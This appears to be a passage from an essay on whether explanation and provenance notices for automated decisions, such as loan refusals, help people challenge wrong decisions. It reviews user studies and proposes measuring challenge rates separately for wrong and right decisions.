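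In the study, explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. A court can be just as respectful when it explains a wrong ruling, so explanations that work this way would probably discourage people who ought to appeal as well as those who ought not to.

### Counting challenges to wrong and right decisions

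A better measure would use two rates:

challenge rate for wrong decisions = wrong decisions challenged ÷ all wrong decisions

challenge rate for right decisions = right decisions challenged ÷ all right decisions

A useful notice raises the first rate, or at least does not lower it, without raising the second much. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. The table uses invented numbers to compare four letters the lender might send.

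| Letter | Wrong refusals challenged | Right refusals challenged | All challenges | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 240 | 25% |
| Reassuring explanation | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 120 | 25% |
| Facts that show people when a refusal is right | 60 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 120 | 50% |
| Facts that also expose hidden errors | 80 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 140 | 57% |

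The reassuring explanation halves every kind of challenge. The letter in the third row stops only mistaken challenges, for instance by showing people that the lender used the right income and that it was too low. The reassuring letter leaves 70 wrong refusals unchallenged and the other leaves 40, but a lender that counted only appeals would think they worked equally well. The letter in the last row leads to more appeals than either and is the best of the four for applicants.

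Both rates are necessary because if a letter persuaded everyone to object, the review team would receive every wrong refusal but also 900 sound ones. The more harm a wrong decision does, the more mistaken challenges are worth accepting for one more justified challenge, so a court should probably accept more of them than a shop that issues store cards. The lender would also have to report how many of the challenged errors it corrected.

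Theoretical work on contesting decisions supports this way of counting. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving a person information she can use to demand that someone revoke a past decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contestability from "recourse", in which the person accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know how to get a more favorable one.

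The same sentence can serve either purpose. If a refusal notice reads "With an income of £2,100 you would have got the loan", an applicant who earns £1,400 learns what she would have to change, while Marta, who already earns £2,100, learns that the lender got her case wrong. An experiment that gives everyone the same imaginary refusal cannot distinguish these two uses, because participants get no facts of their own to compare with the notice.

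### What people ask about a system

Interviews can show what people would want to know about where a prediction came from. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people with little or no experience of AI questioned a researcher about one of two systems. Half discussed an Austrian program, never put into use, for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, and the rest discussed a wristband that detects when an older person falls. The participants were mostly job-seekers, retired people, job counsellors and care workers.

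Participants had half an hour to ask questions before voting on whether to adopt the system. They asked their own questions for the first 15 minutes, and then could consult a list of questions that AI practitioners had written.

Of their nearly 400 questions, only four were about who was responsible for introducing the system. Nine were about how it was developed, and most of those came from job counsellors, who had dealt with software contractors before. Questions about training data mostly came up after people had seen the list, and one job-seeker who read the word "trained" on it took it to mean an ordinary input.

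People needed less prompting to ask which characteristics the employment program considered, how much weight it gave them and why. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis of them and asked whether there was a right of appeal. A counsellor asked how a result could be corrected. These questions fit the view that input data is the most useful part of provenance for the affected person.

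However, the participants were voting on a system, and none of them had a refusal to contest. Someone who has just been refused a loan might care much more about who built the scoring software. The participants also had no reason to ask which version of the system had assessed them, because it had not assessed them yet.

After receiving the answers, six participants felt they understood the system less well, and only three or four felt they understood it better. Some of the decline may have been healthy, as people realised how much they did not know. But nine became more confident in their decision, and greater confidence did not reliably go with greater understanding.

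Many of the questions were about purpose, such as what the employment agency hoped to gain. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people see a system as expressing the aims and values of the institution that uses it, and so want a justification as well as an account of how the system produced the result. Brandes similarly distinguishes the evidence in a decision record, which shows how the decision arose, from the rule and the authority behind it, which show why the decision should stand.

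Marta might accept that her income figure came from Beacon Credit Bureau and still want to know why the lender thinks it fair to rely on a figure nearly two years old. Records of scoring runs don't contain that reason, so someone at the lender has to write it.

### Telling people about the training data

The experiments closest to provenance concern training data. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned the datasheets that developers write for each other into questions and answers for ordinary users about, for example, how the data was collected, which groups of people it included and what errors it contained.

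The researchers first interviewed 17 people about an early prototype. Nine did not know that machine-learning systems could be unfair. Participants understood the entries on who had created, funded and maintained the dataset, but rated them low on usefulness, so the researchers removed them. This is some evidence that people care little about origin, although the participants were few, saw only a prototype and had no decision to contest.

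In the main study, 27 people read explanations for four imaginary systems. The systems for recommending bail decisions and recognising facial expressions had small or unbalanced datasets with known problems. Those for university admissions and voice recognition had fairly balanced data.

| Median rating | Balanced data | Data with problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (scale of 6 to 42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
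| Fairness of the system (scale of 4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

People therefore gave lower ratings when the explanation revealed problems, which is more encouraging than if explanations had raised trust regardless of their content. But the problems appeared only with bail decisions and facial expressions, so the lower ratings may instead reflect a dislike of computers that recommend whom to jail. The study also had no group that rated the systems without an explanation.

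In the interviews, all 27 participants said the explanations had affected their trust, and 22 attributed this to the contents. The other five trusted the systems more simply because the organisation had published something. A developer with poor data could therefore gain the trust of people like those five just by publishing a description of that data.

Participants found the breakdown of people in the dataset especially useful. One participant, who had experience with machine learning, imagined that a university had rejected an applicant from India. If the applicant saw that only 1% of the people in the training data were Indian, she might suspect that the system had not learned to assess people like her. That would give her a reason to ask for a review, though it would not prove that the rejection was wrong.

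Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, report on their later study with 32 people, which compared short and detailed explanations of training data. People who read the detailed versions trusted the systems more, thought them fairer and felt they understood them better. The detailed versions took more mental effort, though the average effort was only moderate, and people still preferred them.

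The researchers warn that an explanation can look successful on all these measures when people only feel that they understand. They tried to test real understanding by asking participants to name a system's strengths and weaknesses, but found the answers hard to mark because people could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same facts. Responses to a planted error would be easier to mark. If the notice contained an income figure that contradicted the participant's payslip, the marker would only need to check whether she noticed it.

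### Explanations, human oversight and a right to object

Letting people contest a decision may help them more than telling them that a human was involved. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. Most people in the Melbourne survey valued safeguards such as human oversight, but they were answering a general question and may react differently when a decision has gone against them.

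Perceived fairness is a poor substitute for measuring how often people challenge decisions, because a company could make a procedure feel fair by printing the address of an appeals team that never changes a decision.

The type of explanation also affects perceived fairness. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of experiments, explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a system had distributed something unevenly, and raised it when they helped people see that the benefits were equal. The review also covers a 2019 experiment by Dodge and colleagues that compared four kinds of explanation of the same model.

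Two of these explanations were better at exposing unfair differences between cases. One described how a person's data would have to differ to change the result, and the other compared the person with someone in the training data. Listing every input with its influence, or giving statistics for people in the same demographic group, made participants more confident that they understood the model, and they then thought it was fairer. A lender that wanted fewer complaints would have a reason to choose the list of inputs or the group statistics.

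None of the studies in this section told people which company had built a system, or which version had assessed them, and then measured whether they got better at spotting wrong decisions. The closest is probably *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), an online experiment in which participants learned that an algorithm had passed or failed them on a qualification test, with the result chosen at random. The experiment also varied whether the algorithm's error rates differed between demographic groups, and what participants read about its development, including how transparent the process was and how much humans took part. It measured how fair participants thought the algorithm was, so even a strong effect would not show that knowing about a system's development helps people contest mistakes.

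### A direct test

Researchers could run such a test without much difficulty. Each participant would receive a short file about an imaginary applicant, with a payslip and a list of debts, and then a refusal letter. The refusal would be right for half of the participants and based on a planted error for the rest, such as an old income or someone else's debt. Researchers would randomly vary the letters, from a bare refusal to a notice that lists the input data and its sources.

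Participants would earn money for challenging a wrong refusal and lose a little for challenging a right one, so that objecting could cost them money. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the challenge rate from 60% to 80% would require about 82 people with wrong refusals per letter. If the Dublin study had split its 859 participants evenly between three letters and made half of the decisions wrong, it would have had about 143 people with wrong decisions per letter.

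The same design could separate the effect of disclosing the developer's name from that of disclosing the version number. Some of the wrong refusals would come from a known fault in version 3.2, and some participants would receive a public list of faults along with the version number. The number alone would probably help nobody, but with the list it might help people find errors they could not find by checking their own data.

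Participants could also try changes themselves. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to test a decision with modified inputs and use the results as evidence in an appeal, without seeing inside the model. It argues that an ordinary explanation treats the decision as final and lets the organisation choose what to disclose, whereas a person contesting a decision needs to direct the inquiry herself. Marta could enter £2,100, see the refusal change to an approval and send the result to the lender.

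The proposal is based on procedural fairness and includes no claim that such tests would improve outcomes. The tests could also mislead people. If the model is wrong, someone may enter all the correct facts, get another refusal and wrongly conclude that the decision was sound. An experiment should therefore include wrong refusals that people could not detect by changing the inputs.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* suggests also testing the effect of telling people how uncertain the model was about them. This is not really an explanation, but it can help them argue for overturning the decision. It could improve both challenge rates if errors are concentrated among the uncertain cases, because people with confident and correct refusals would have less reason to object. But it would also discourage a challenge from someone whose confident refusal rested on a false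 debt.

Errors are easier to find in a file than in life, where people lose payslips and forget dates. But real applicants know their own circumstances far better than they could know an invented person's. A lender could settle the matter by randomly sending its real applicants different notices. It would have to audit the challenged refusals and a sample of the unchallenged ones to find out how many were wrong.

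### Whether disclosure puts the work on the wrong person

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy". People may have a right to information but lack the time, money or expertise to use it. If a regulator treats notifying people as a sufficient remedy, the organisation can leave individuals to find its errors, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

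This objection is right about disclosure on its own. It is less persuasive if the deployer must also check its data and correct each error for everyone affected, because people would then have to find only the errors the deployer could not. Withholding the income figure from Marta would not save her any work, since she would have to find it herself before disputing it.

People also differ in how much they can do with a notice. If applicants challenge 60% of wrong decisions, the rate could be 80% among confident applicants and 40% among those who are ill, have little money or read the language poorly. Researchers should therefore report the rate separately for each group, because a new notice that helps only confident applicants would raise the average while widening the gap.

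The steps that follow the notice can narrow the gap. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test: whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. For private companies, this could mean a separate internal appeals unit with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The paper also recommends making appeals easy to file, helping those affected, and letting reviewers see material about the model when a person's case depends on it.

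### Seeing a system and understanding it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, argued in 2018 that people can see inside a system without understanding it or having the power to change it. The interviews by Schmude and colleagues partly support this argument. Some participants knew they were missing something but could not say what. Others thought their opinion would make no difference, and one job-seeker believed the system served the agency's interests rather than their own.

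How strong the objection is depends on what an organisation discloses. Marta can easily check an income figure. She would need more knowledge to judge whether her score was affected by the training set having few recent job-changers, and she probably could not judge a list of model parameters at all. So the objection is a reason to start by disclosing facts that people can check, and to give the rest to someone who can interpret it.

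*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) instead proposes telling people more about how a system was developed, including what its developers took for granted. This could expose a bad choice that affected everyone, such as treating irregular income as a sign of unreliability. But a person who wants to contest an assumption has to argue about what the lender ought to do, which is harder than sending in a payslip. A consumer organisation may be better placed to make that argument.

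### Long notices

People can also fail to use information because there is too much of it. Anik and Bunt's participants were each paid $20 and spent an average of 31 minutes on four explanations and the accompanying questionnaires. Few applicants would spend that long reading about a model's training data after being refused a store card. Most participants saw no need for such explanations in low-stakes systems such as film recommendations, but all wanted them for high-stakes systems.

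The usual solution is a layered notice, which shows a short statement first and lets the reader open further details. In their later study, Anik and Bunt found that this format did not reliably reduce mental effort, although it helped people feel they had learned something. Participants read only some parts of the detailed explanations.

Layered disclosure may still be worthwhile, but the order matters. If a false debt appears only behind the third link, many of the people it harms will miss it. The top layer should contain the decision, the personal facts that mattered most, where they came from, and a way to correct them. The developer, the version and the human's part in the decision could come next, followed by the complete list of inputs and a description of the training data. Brandes cites a user study which found that the structure of a disclosure affects whether it achieves its purpose,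 so lenders should test the order on applicants before choosing one.

Anik and Bunt add that an explanation should lead to something the reader can do, such as reporting a concern or asking for a human. They also suggest labelling explanations with what they cannot show. For example, a description of training data might include a note that it helps people judge whom the data covers but does not confirm that any individual prediction is correct. This might reduce the false reassurance a detailed notice can give, though they have not tested it.

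### Gaming and needless complaints

Deployers worry that people will exploit what they learn from disclosure. The ICO's *Benefits and risks* accepts this concern for systems that look for wrongdoing. A fraudster who knew a bank flagged transfers above £900 would send £899. The ICO still expects organisations to disclose as much of their reasoning as they can in such cases, and to record why they withheld the rest. It is reviewing the guidance after a change in Britain's data protection law.

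For most other decisions, the ICO sees relatively little risk and some benefit in disclosure, because people can legitimately change their behaviour to get a better result. Someone who learns that a missed card payment counted against her may start paying on time. The guidance also advises organisations to start from full openness and justify each limit.

Much provenance information is harder to exploit than a list of rules. Marta gains no unfair advantage by learning that Beacon supplied her income, and the lender can ask for a payslip before it accepts a new figure. A right to test modified inputs carries more risk, since someone could try hundreds of combinations to find the easiest lie that would work. The lender could limit the number of tests and require evidence for any input that changes the result.

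Another worry is that candid notices will encourage groundless complaints. One machine-learning expert interviewed by Anik and Bunt feared that if an explanation had a section on problems with the dataset, people would always blame the dataset, whether or not the system was fair. That could happen, and it would raise the challenge rate for right decisions. If the rate for wrong decisions also rose, the deployer would have to weigh the extra reviews against the errors they corrected.

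### Putting many people's notices together

A lender can look for faults in a new version of a scoring system by searching its own records, but an outsider has to collect notices from many people. Suppose a consumer group collects 100 refusal notices from version 3.1 and 100 from version 3.2. If 15 of the version 3.1 refusals and 40 of the version 3.2 refusals relied on income figures more than a year old, the update may have made old data more harmful. The group could discover this only if the notices gave the version and the date of each income figure.

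People already rely on others' opinions of a system. Several participants interviewed by Schmude and colleagues wanted to know what their families, the job centre's staff or the researcher thought of the system, and one asked whether the researcher would have voted for it. Asking others saves effort but leaves people dependent on their judgment, so an adviser should have no stake in the decision.

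In 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to donate copies of their reports from the credit bureau SCHUFA, and journalists from *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed them. Pooled reports can reveal patterns that a credit bureau does not disclose, and journalists can then ask the company questions that a single customer would struggle to get answered.

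Donated records are not a random sample. People with bad scores may be more likely to donate theirs, so the share of donors with a low score is an unreliable estimate of the share in the whole population. Comparisons between versions are somewhat more reliable, but publicity about a new version can still bias them if it prompts that version's angriest customers to take part. A regulator that can demand a random sample from the lender would avoid this problem.

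Pooling also puts many people's incomes and debts in one place. An advocate could often remove names and account numbers and keep only the details needed for the comparison, such as the version, the result and the age of each figure. If the group finds a fault, it can ask the lender to reassess everyone who was refused under that version, including people who never opened the letter.
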